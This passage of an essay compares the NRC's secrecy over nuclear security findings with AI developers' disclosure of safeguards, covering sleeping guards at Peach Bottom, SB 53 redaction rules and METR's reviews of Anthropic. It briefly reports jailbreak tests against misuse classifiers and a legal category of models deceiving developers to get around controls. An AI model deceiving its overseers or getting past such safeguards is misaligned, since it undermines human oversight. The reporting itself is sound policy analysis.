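Other evidence suggests that wider interviews could have worked. Exelon began interviewing nearly all of Wackenhut's staff at the plant on 15 September, and by 18 September several guards had named the colleague they believed had made the recordings. They may have been more willing to talk because they knew a reporter had the story. But by May the guard who made them had filmed five colleagues and shown the recordings to someone outside the security force, so wider interviews might well have reached him or someone who knew about the recordings.

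### A rating released because the story was already public

On 9 October the NRC briefed the press on its findings. In its *Statement for Peach Bottom Press Briefing* (2007), the agency said it was being "as open as possible in this instance" because the concerns were already in the media. It said that security had not been "significantly degraded", since a plant does not rely on a single group of guards, and that overtime was apparently not a factor.

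The December inspection report was less reassuring, finding that the plant had fallen below its required minimum number of available responders because several guards were inattentive at once. This finding and the earlier assurance could both be true if the plant's other defences made up for the inattentive guards. The public could not check, because the NRC withheld the attachment containing its analysis of the finding's significance. It sent the attachment to state officials in Pennsylvania and Maryland and to one member of Congress, Nita Lowey.

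The report gave the rating only as "preliminary greater than green". On 7 February 2008, the NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (2008) told the Commissioners that the regional office would instead publicly identify the finding as white, "due to the level of information already publicly available". The NRC issued the white finding on 12 February.

Releasing the colour was sensible, because a white rating could hardly help an attacker who had seen the guards asleep on television. But without the video, the public would normally have learned only that the finding was "greater than green", from a cover letter that didn't mention sleeping guards.

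Klein (2008), in *Statement of NRC Chairman Dale E. Klein at Peach Bottom*, admitted the day after the notice that "The NRC missed it. The plant missed it," but maintained that the plant's overall security had been adequate throughout. In January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000, after giving the company credit for correcting the problem promptly. The agency's investigators had concluded that the guards were deliberately inattentive, according to Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties.

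The policy of withholding security findings did not cause or prolong this failure. The NRC had no finding about sleeping guards to withhold until autumn 2007, so even a full public report on the spring inspection would not have mentioned them. But a different kind of confidentiality made Exelon's investigation less effective. The regional office held back details of the letter, apparently to protect the former manager and the guards who had talked to him. One of Exelon's investigators told the inspector general that the company might have approached the review differently with more information.

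### Five questions for every plant

The NRC soon looked for the same problem elsewhere. That November, the NRC (2007) wrote to Senator Arlen Specter that its inspectors were making random, unannounced visits to guard posts at all nuclear plants, including at weekends. Inspectors had already found inattentive guards during routine tours of Indian Point and Beaver Valley that year. At Turkey Point in Florida, where Wackenhut also supplied the guards, a 2006 investigation had found guards "wilfully inattentive to duty", and in April 2008 the NRC proposed a fine of $130,000.

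On 12 December 2007 the NRC (2007) sent Bulletin 2007-01 to the licensees of all operating reactors and of the fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium. The bulletin, itself a public document, described a "negative trend" across the country and asked five questions:

- How do you identify, report and document inattentiveness among guards, especially where guards cover for each other?
- How do you make sure that staff report security concerns and know that they will not face retaliation?
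- How do you make sure that supervisors enforce the programme under which employees watch each other for signs of trouble?
- What have your own assessments of these matters found in the past two years?
- How do you assess your oversight of contractors?

Licensees had 60 days to reply and had to mark any sensitive information themselves. UCS looked for the replies in the NRC's online library in 2008 and found that licensees had made very different choices about what to mark.

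| Licensee or plant | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Exelon, Fermi 2 | The whole reply |
| Callaway, South Texas Project | Part of the reply |
| Vermont Yankee, Indian Point | Only the covering letter |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | Nothing |

UCS argued that either Exelon had disclosed sensitive information or TVA had withheld information that was not sensitive. But both companies could have been right, because the NRC had asked for specific examples and TVA's might have been more revealing. Still, it is hard to see why TVA's covering letter needed protection when other licensees had published theirs. Exelon, whose guards had caused the scandal, was among the most open licensees. UCS asked the NRC to give licensees clear guidance in future and to require them to publish at least their covering letters.

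David Lochbaum of UCS requested TVA's reply under FOIA on 26 August 2008. He told the NRC the request was urgent because the agency's consultation on security openness would close on 5 September. The NRC did not release the 24-page reply until 5 December, according to its *Web package for FOIA/PA-2008-0310* (2008). By then, NRC staff had sent the Commissioners their recommendations on openness.

In this case, withholding did small but direct harm, because UCS had to comment on the NRC's disclosure policy without seeing a document that could have served as evidence. There is no sign that the withholding made any plant less secure. The NRC's staff could read TVA's reply all along, and the NRC's *Closure for Bulletin 2007-01 "Security Officer Attentiveness"* (2010) records that they asked for more information before closing the matter in March 2010.

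### The uranium spill in Tennessee

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, is one of the two fuel plants covered in the NRC's annual security report to Congress. The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) does not apply to it because it is a fuel plant.

The NRC restricted information about such plants in stages, according to its 2008 background paper. Before the September 2001 attacks, it included the results of physical security inspections in public reports. Afterward, it moved them to an addendum that it withheld. In 2004 the Department of Energy raised security concerns about certain fuel plants, and the NRC began withholding all its safety and security inspection information about them. This went further than the policy for power reactors, where safety findings stayed public.

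In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Erwin plant. If enough of this liquid collects in one place, it can start a nuclear chain reaction and give anyone nearby a dangerous dose of radiation. No chain reaction occurred, and nobody was hurt. The public learned of the spill more than a year later, when the NRC described it in a yearly report to Congress on serious incidents. In July 2007, John Dingell and Bart Stupak of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Klein to object to the secrecy.

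Later that year, in memorandum SRM-SECY-07-0129, the Commissioners ordered the staff to redact and release many of the safety documents the agency had withheld since 2004. The staff had finished by the time of the 2008 background paper, which does not mention the spill or the congressmen's letter.

Secrecy prevented people living nearby from asking what had gone wrong and whether the plant had fixed it, though it did not cause the leak. The 2007 order also suggests that the original policy was too broad. If the staff could remove the sensitive passages from many of the safety documents in 2007, they could probably have done so in 2004, though it would have taken staff time. The NRC continued to treat these plants differently, however. When its staff proposed more openness about security in November 2008, they wrote that the agency still needed to withhold certain information about some of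 them.

### Fire-protection documents that nobody asked to hide

*Senseless Deprivation* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports that the NRC withheld whole licensing and emergency planning documents for about ten years, as Merrifield had feared in 2004. Under the agency's October 2004 guidance, staff marked documents from plant owners about fire protection or emergency planning as "initially profiled as nonpublic". Staff would review a document for release if someone requested it, but the public version of the online library did not list these documents even by title, so outsiders had little way of knowing what to request.

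Lochbaum had followed the NRC closely for years but discovered the practice only by chance. After he spoke to the Commissioners at a public briefing on fire protection in June 2014, an NRC manager told him about the withheld papers. He then filed FOIA requests covering every operating plant. On 3 October the NRC added hundreds of fire-protection documents to its public library.

Some documents were reports of fire-protection problems at plants. Others concerned requests the NRC had approved years earlier, in which owners asked to change their fire-protection requirements or be exempted from them.

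| Plant | Document from the owner | NRC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point | Answers about a requested exemption, 12 July 2006 | 27 September 2006 |
| Browns Ferry | Request to change the licence, 15 November 2006 | 25 April 2007 |
| Oconee | Request to change three licences, 1 June 2006 | 29 February 2008 |

The NRC announced the approvals, but the public could not read these documents until 2014. The owners had not asked the agency to keep any of them secret, although NRC rules let them do so. Lochbaum had not yet found any redactions in the released papers and concluded that the agency had never had a legitimate reason to withhold them. The lack of redactions is strong evidence that the documents were harmless in 2014. It is slightly weaker evidence that they were harmless in 2006, when the NRC might have been more cautious, but Lochbaum says the agency withheld them by default rather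 than because a review had found them sensitive.

These were licensing papers and owners' reports, so the case falls outside the ROP's rules on security findings. It is also the clearest example of secrecy itself doing harm. Federal rules let the public comment on licensing decisions or intervene in them, but people could not do either properly without the requests and supporting papers. Lochbaum describes a loss of the right to take part. He does not identify a decision that would have turned out differently or a plant that became less safe as a result.

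When Lochbaum wrote in October 2014, the NRC had still not released any of the emergency planning documents he had requested. It told him that the volume, more than 550 pages per reactor on average, was slowing its work. Meanwhile, the owners of several closed or closing reactors, including Vermont Yankee, were asking the agency to let them scale back their emergency plans.

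## The critics' case against withholding, and the replies

The NRC's July 2008 request for comments on security openness gave critics of the 2004 decision a formal chance to argue against it. In Secrecy News' *NRC Proposes to Increase Openness on Security Info* (2008), Lochbaum of UCS traced the request to anger in Congress over the Erwin uranium spill. He called it a "bureaucratic effort to extricate themselves from the hole they dug". The anger probably helped prompt the request, since the staff told the Commissioners of their plans less than four months after two congressmen complained. But the Commissioners had asked for ideas on openness in August 2005, before the spill, so the pressure for openness was older than Lochbaum suggested.

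### What each side asked for

The NRC staff sorted the comments into three groups. Members of the public wanted timely information about their local plant, especially the results of force-on-force exercises. The industry and the Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the agency was already very open and had struck a reasonable balance between the public's right to know and the need for protection. The third group was UCS and POGO, and the staff understood them to want a level of openness closer to that before September 2001.

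This summary leaves out a difference between the two groups. UCS accepted that the attacks had forced the NRC to withhold more from the public. It wanted the colours, indicators and short descriptions that the NRC had put back online in early 2002, after checking whether terrorists could use them. In effect, it accepted the limits the NRC set after the attacks but objected to how the agency changed them in 2004. It also asked for the procedure the NRC uses to assign a colour to a security finding. It thought people would more readily accept that most findings were minor if they could see how a plant's other defences backed up the one that failed.

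POGO asked the NRC to disclose more about exercises in which guards failed to protect a target set: when and why the defence failed, whether the attackers reached the targets, what damage they could have done, whether other plants might share the problem, and how the licensee fixed it. That is more than the NRC disclosed about Vermont Yankee in 2002, when it withheld the exact weaknesses. POGO's only condition was that the release not reveal current vulnerabilities.

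POGO accepted some secrecy. In a 2005 comment on another NRC rule, it recalled that soon after the September 11 attacks it had urged the Department of Energy to take down detailed maps showing guard posts and hidden vaults at nuclear weapons sites.

In the six questions it sent the NRC in August 2004, Public Citizen challenged the agency's reasons for withholding findings and its authority to decide alone what information was dangerous, but did not say which information the agency should withhold.

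The staff also said UCS and POGO wanted the NRC to release everything that was not classified, Safeguards Information or marked for official use only. That rule would have settled little, because the NRC had marked the security findings themselves for official use only.

### Weaknesses that a plant has corrected

UCS argued that a finding is of no use to an attacker once the plant has dealt with the weakness it describes. In its view, even someone who guessed exactly what had gone wrong at Vermont Yankee would have gained nothing, because an NRC specialist had confirmed the remedy. The NRC had used similar reasoning in its 2004 letter to Public Citizen to justify leaving older findings online.

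The best reply, from the NRC's 2005 guide to Safeguards Information, is that another plant may have the same weakness without its operators knowing. This is an argument against part of POGO's request. If the NRC published a weakness before operators of other plants had checked for it, attackers could try to exploit it at those plants.

But the NRC can tell other licensees to look for the weakness, and once they have corrected it, this reason for withholding no longer applies. After the sleeping-guards incident at Peach Bottom, the agency took about three months to send questions to every operating plant. Withholding a problem from the public is harder to defend if the agency does not also warn the other plants, and GAO testified in 2004 that the NRC had no system for sharing such lessons. The staff's 2008 proposal dealt with shared weaknesses by releasing nothing about a problem until licensees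 had corrected or compensated for it, whether it affected one plant or many.

The NRC's staff also objected in 2006 that several years of reports could let readers track a plant's performance in one area of security. A plant whose guards had failed three exercises might fail a fourth, even if the licensee had fixed the cause of each failure. This is a reasonable worry about a long and detailed record, but a single colour is a much poorer guide to future failures, especially since a serious finding usually brings extra inspections to the plant.

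UCS's argument is therefore a good reason to publish a finding's colour and general area, but it justifies publishing the technical details only after the NRC has made sure that other plants do not have the same weakness.

### Weaknesses that a plant is only compensating for

Some permanent repairs take months, and the plant depends on compensatory measures in the meantime. UCS thought the NRC should publish findings about these problems too, in the first quarterly update after the licensee had adequately compensated for them. UCS argued that publication was safe if the measures worked, and that if the NRC was reluctant to publish, it was conceding that the measures had "little or no value" and that only attackers' ignorance protected the public.

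The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the measures help but are not as good as a repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would have the following chances of success:

| State of the plant | Chance that an attack succeeds | Increase over a sound plant |
|---|---|---|
| No known weakness | 10% | – |
| Weakness with extra guards | 20% | 10 points |
| Weakness with no extra protection | 50% | 40 points |

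If publication leads attackers to choose the weakened plant over a sound one, it raises their chance of success by 40 percentage points when nobody has acted and by 10 when extra guards are in place. Better measures reduce the danger of publishing, but they remove it only if they protect the plant as well as the repair would. Some also work less well when attackers know about them, because a team that expects an extra guard at a particular door can plan for one.

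The measures GAO found ranged from one guard checking a door every 12 hours to new equipment that NRC inspectors stayed to see installed. Diaz (2004) told Representative Edward Markey that when an exercise showed a significant weakness in a plant's defence, inspectors always stayed until suitable measures were in place. That is reassuring about the worst failures in exercises, but inspectors had found the 12-hourly check in a routine inspection.

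UCS's challenge does expose a tension in the 2006 rule on cover letters. The NRC was satisfied that compensatory measures made a plant safe enough to keep running, yet it would not release a letter about an exploitable weakness until the licensee had made a permanent repair. The two positions are compatible if the measures are adequate but not as good as a repair. That would justify delaying the letter, as the NRC did, but not keeping the finding's colour secret after the repair.

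The strongest argument for withholding even the colour was the NRC's (2004) argument about terrorists' choice of target. The table suggests that this would matter only if the plant were still weaker than others when the finding appeared and the colour changed the terrorists' choice. They would presumably also consider how close a plant is to a large city and how easily they could reach the plant.

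Under UCS's timetable, some findings would have been published while the plants were in the middle row of the table, so the NRC's concern had some basis. Publishing only after the permanent repair would have removed most of that concern. The NRC has also weakened its own argument since 2012 by publishing each plant's column in the Action Matrix, from which readers can often work out a finding's colour.

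### Whether publicity makes plants improve

UCS compared the public ratings to a report card that investors read. It said Wall Street had been known to lower its projections for a company whose ratings got worse, which gave licensees a reason to avoid serious findings and to recover from them quickly. UCS argued that by hiding the security ratings, the NRC was protecting poor performers and making its own rules harder to enforce.

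UCS described the market's reaction to safety ratings, and it did not name a company or give a figure. Investors may also have been reacting to the expected cost of repairs and extra inspections, which a licensee has to pay whether or not the NRC publishes the finding. Publication would still let investors learn about those costs sooner.

POGO's first of two cases was Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, where mock attackers overwhelmed the guards and reached highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The laboratory put compensatory measures in place. POGO said that after a news magazine reported the failure, officials ordered improvements in training and weapons testing across the Department of Energy's sites, and that nobody treated the public discussion as a guide for terrorists.

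The order of events fits POGO's argument, but the department had called the result "catastrophic", so it might have ordered the changes without the article. The lack of an attack afterwards also doesn't show that publication was safe, because attacks on nuclear sites are so rare that nobody would expect one either way.

In its second case, Peach Bottom, POGO reported that other plants became more vigilant after the video of the sleeping guards, and that one licensee told staff to watch for inattention and overtime "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". This is direct evidence that embarrassment at one company can influence another, but it comes from a single unnamed licensee. By then the NRC was also making unannounced visits to guard posts and had sent its five questions to every plant.

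In both cases, the news coverage included vivid details. A yellow square on a government website might have had much less effect, so the cases support POGO's request for details better than UCS's request for colours.

There is also evidence that licensees respond to the regulator without publicity. GAO's 2006 review did not name the plant whose licensee spent $37 million after performing poorly in exercises, so the licensee had little to fear from its neighbours or the press. The NRC's orders and the prospect of another inspection seem to have been enough pressure.

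Publishing the results might also give licensees more reason to prepare for the test and to dispute a bad rating, without necessarily improving the defence on an ordinary night. POGO complained that plants knew about an exercise six to eight months in advance and could choose which guards took part, and that the guards knew to within two or three hours when the attack would come. In the 1990s, when results were still public, more than half the plants that GAO studied strengthened their defences for the exercise.

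A better test would compare security with safety at the same plants. The NRC withheld security ratings after August 2004 and kept publishing safety ratings, so if publicity matters much, security should have improved less than safety. But the agency also introduced tougher security requirements, more frequent exercises and new rating methods in those years, and separating their effects from that of secrecy would be very hard.

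The NRC's staff nevertheless agreed with critics that publicity improves licensees' performance to some extent. In 2006 they listed an "additional incentive for licensees to improve performance" among the advantages of publishing cover letters with results. They gave no data either, but they were arguing for only a modest change and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The size of the effect is unknown, and the GAO case suggests that the NRC can get large improvements without publicity.

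Publicity may influence the regulator too. Markey made this argument in a separate dispute after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. According to TMIA's *Markey*, a statement posted by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, he feared that the NRC would keep American plants' worst vulnerabilities secret and might use that secrecy "to avoid taking all necessary regulatory action". GAO's findings on the sleeping guard and the unsearched visitors give that worry some basis, since an agency may find it easier to call a problem minor when nobody can check.

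### What the public lost in the design of the ratings

Before September 2001, the NRC discussed security policy at public meetings almost every month. Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman, who was then at the Nuclear Control Institute and later joined UCS, attended regularly. The meetings led to two staff papers in June 2001. UCS said that after the security pages disappeared in 2004, outsiders could no longer discuss whether the security indicators and inspection procedures worked.

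UCS and Public Citizen gave examples of what the public had contributed in the past.

| Contribution | Result, according to the group |
|---|---|
| Citizen groups' campaign on truck bombs, early 1990s | Plants had to defend against truck bombs |
| *Voices from Inside the Fences*, a report of September 2002 | "A major factor" in the NRC's April 2003 orders on guards' fitness for duty and training |
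| Petition by UCS and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, April 2003 | "A major factor" in a later rule on how security and safety measures affect each other |

The truck-bomb campaign is the most relevant because Public Citizen said the groups had used information from the NRC about plants' security. The groups were not the only influence on the NRC's truck-bomb rule, which it adopted in 1994, after the February 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

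The other two examples show that outsiders had useful ideas, but also that they could contribute without full access. Both date from after the attacks, when the NRC had already restricted a good deal of security information. UCS acknowledged this and said the public had succeeded "despite" the restrictions. It thought the restrictions had prevented other improvements, which is plausible but impossible to check.

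The NRC could reply that it had not excluded the public. Its head of security, Roy Zimmerman, told a public meeting in September 2006 that the agency had held such meetings about twice a year since the attacks. According to the NRC's transcript, the participants included UCS, Greenpeace, Mothers for Peace and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko told them that the agency was working on three security rules, each of which had gone out for public comment or soon would.

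Comments sometimes changed a rule. The NRC narrowed some definitions in its revised proposal on Safeguards Information in response to criticism, according to *Nuclear Commission Re-proposes Secrecy Rule* by OMB Watch, a group that campaigned for open government. OMB Watch called the improvements slight and complained that the NRC had rejected most of the group's larger objections.

Public Citizen's *Nuclear Agency Illegally Hid Information From the Public* (2004) describes how the group and Mothers for Peace went to court to get a say in security requirements that the NRC had issued in April 2003 without inviting comments. By the time of the 2006 meeting, the agency had opened a rule on the design basis threat to public comment.

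These opportunities were mostly about general policy. Zimmerman asked people not to discuss any one plant at length, and nobody could use recent findings to argue that an indicator was missing problems or that a colour was too lenient. In November 2008 the NRC's staff conceded to the Commissioners that withholding the assessments had "precluded effective public involvement in the security oversight process". The staff had also kept the security assessment letters and meetings separate to protect sensitive information, but had found little benefit in doing so.

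UCS proposed that the NRC open its Commission briefings and its staff's meetings with industry to the public, closing parts of them when necessary. It pointed out that Congress had done this with its hearings on nuclear security since the attacks, and that some of those hearings had been broadcast. UCS agreed to leave the room when licensees discussed how the rules applied to a real event at a particular plant. Outsiders could then have commented on the rating method without seeing any protected details, and it is hard to find a security objection to that. By 2025 the NRC's staff were setting out their proposed grid for assigning colours in a public paper.

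Secrecy could also make critics unsure what they were allowed to say. In September 2003 POGO wrote to Diaz to question how the NRC had tested the defences at Indian Point. By POGO's account, the agency asked it to stop circulating the letter because some passages contained Safeguards Information, would not say which ones, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. POGO hired a lawyer and threatened to sue. The NRC then identified the passages, and POGO resumed its criticism without them.

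That dispute was over a class of information the law protects, and POGO acknowledged that its talks with the agency had helped both sides. But a smaller group, or a resident without a lawyer, might have stopped talking about the plant.

### Whether secrecy costs the NRC its credibility

The NRC announced the 2004 policy at a public meeting in August, more than four months after the Commissioners voted for it. A spokesman said the agency had kept the vote quiet while its staff worked on the details. CBS News' *Feds Mum On Nuclear Lapses* reports that Zimmerman told the meeting, "We need to blacken some of our processes". Michele Boyd of Public Citizen answered that the public had "zero confidence" in the NRC and that secrecy would not increase it. Markey said the policy would "further deepen public skepticism of the commission's performance".

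Markey wrote to the agency on 23 August, asking why it had made the decision and why it could not publish even information that did not reveal a particular reactor's weaknesses. He also requested all of its correspondence on the subject, including any with the nuclear industry. Diaz replied on 1 October. He largely repeated his public statement from August and did not explain how an attacker could use a finding's colour. He partly answered Markey's second question by mentioning a planned public report with general information, and said the correspondence would follow separately.

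Markey accepted some withholding. When the NRC closed its online library that autumn, he wrote again to ask about it, but according to the NRC's reply, he recognised that the closure was necessary because some documents might help terrorists.

John Dingell took a similar position in 2007 after the Erwin spill. He asked the agency to withhold "only those documents that contain security sensitive information" and to restore the rest. The two congressmen who pressed the NRC hardest accepted that it had to keep some information secret, but objected to how much other information it had withheld along with it.

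Boyd's remark is weak evidence that secrecy destroys trust. The NRC had been publishing security findings until that summer, so if confidence was already at zero, the new policy could not have been the cause. Publishing bad results can also damage confidence. Critics would answer that people should lose confidence in a plant that keeps failing its tests.

POGO's reaction to the annual report for 2007 is a better example of how secrecy leads to distrust. One of its staff had watched more than 50 force-on-force exercises at the Department of Energy's weapons sites and had seen significant failures at many of them, so POGO found it hard to believe that the NRC's inspections had produced only five findings. But POGO also said that the NRC's mock attackers were fewer and more lightly armed than they should have been. An easier test could explain the low number without anyone hiding failures. Readers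 could not tell an easy test from a strong defence, because the NRC published the number of findings without enough detail about the exercises.

The most thoughtful discussion of the problem came from inside the Commission. In *P.C. for a New Era*, a speech to an NRC conference, Jaczko (2006) argued that public confidence matters most in security because the agency cannot always make its reasons public. He said that sooner or later the best it can do is say "trust us". Jaczko had once worked for Markey, but he included licensees and Congress in the public, and he did not expect people who trusted the NRC to agree with it.

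Jaczko's clearest example was a safety problem at several plants, which had leaked low levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, without the NRC's knowledge. Even if every leak turned out to be harmless, he said, people would doubt that the agency could quickly discover a dangerous one, and its staff would have to spend time reassuring them instead of dealing with more serious problems. The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom raised the same doubt the following year.

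The Nuclear Energy Institute's defence of the existing balance does little to answer this. It pointed to the NRC's public meetings, cover letters and website, and to its contacts with Congress and the states, but in 2008 the website did not show security ratings and the letters did not say what a finding concerned. The Institute also represents the companies that a bad rating would embarrass. That does not make its defence wrong, but it was unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubted the NRC.

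Jaczko thought the agency should keep asking whether it had a valid legal or security reason to withhold information. If the answer was a "certain 'yes'", it should protect the information but look for ways to summarise it. If the answer was no, it should release the information promptly. He did not say what to do when the answer was "perhaps", and no one could make a stronger case than that for withholding the colour of a finding. The NRC's 2002 guidance had told staff to release information when they were unsure.

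## What AI developers publish about their safeguards and what they withhold

AI developers publish test results for some of their safeguards, while the NRC does not publish such results for a plant's guards. A company usually releases a new model with a system card, a document that describes what the model can do, what could go wrong and which tests the company ran. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports.

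But the developer chooses which results to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September 2026 essay that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Test results for misuse filters

One common safeguard against misuse is a classifier, a separate AI model that reads conversations and blocks those in which a user seeks, for example, help with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic published test results for such classifiers in 2025.

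OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided as a precaution to treat the product as highly capable in biology, a level at which its own policy requires extra safeguards. The card describes a two-stage monitor that first picks out conversations about biology and then judges whether they are dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96 per cent of the conversations it should have, and the second caught 84 per cent.

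Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts, in which the classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the classifiers, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

OpenAI's 84 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test conversations were, because it would be a poor result against clumsy requests but a respectable one against experts. Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret because most of the attacks worked when nothing was blocking them. Its public challenge is better evidence than that figure, since the company did not choose the attackers' methods. Neither company published its full set of test prompts, which is reasonable because attackers could study the ones that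 got through.

A developer's tests can also miss a fault in a filter. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, two of the report's four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". One was for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The other was for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised that rating in retrospect after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

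Readers of the earlier rating could not have known about the gap, and Anthropic did not know about it either. Publishing more evidence at the time would have helped only if an outsider had noticed what the company's staff missed.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report was moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A company that volunteers an embarrassing error has shown some good faith, but readers cannot tell whether it left out a worse one.

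### What the law lets developers leave out

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced kind, and places the most duties on the largest companies. Every year, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

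Large developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

*California SB 53* (2025) allows the developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

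These duties apply to redactions, so a company that summarises its evidence instead of blacking it out may have nothing to justify. For example, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. It gave only summaries of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

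SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law mostly defines these incidents as ones that have caused harm, but it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A gap in a classifier would probably not count unless someone had exploited it with serious results.

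Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give a full report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish a summary as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The summary describes the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

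In Europe, a regulator receives the full report, but the code does not require the company to explain each removal to the public. In California, the company must give the public an explanation, but it keeps the unredacted text and does not routinely send it to the state.

### The terms on which outsiders look

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it cannot share all its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Instead, it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" so that METR could publish its own conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

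METR's terms have differed between projects. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development.

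| METR's project | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

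Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. In November, Anthropic redacted a great deal. METR had seen much more by then and had more to reveal, so the increase in redactions does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive. A report may have no redactions simply because the reviewer had little access.

The reviewer's ability to tell readers that something is missing, and how important it is, matters more. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's Lucas Sato listed the removals on the forum LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,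 similarly states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its findings.

### The assessment of research at Anthropic

METR could not give that assurance in November. Its assessment concerns the pace of AI research, not safeguards against misuse, but it is an unusually well-documented case in which an outside reviewer's conclusion was published without most of the supporting evidence.

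Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

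The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic using only these figures could argue that the acceleration was slight.

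METR had more evidence to work with. It wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

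Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that the unpublished evidence made a stronger case than the public figures. It may, but METR also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Full publication might have widened the argument instead of settling it, but it would have let people outside the two organisations take part.

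Alongside its assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public August report with a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions expressed different degrees of certainty. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version added a central estimate of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). However, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed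 this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers could not have learned either fact from the public report. That alone made METR's access worthwhile, even with the redactions.

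### A request from Parliament

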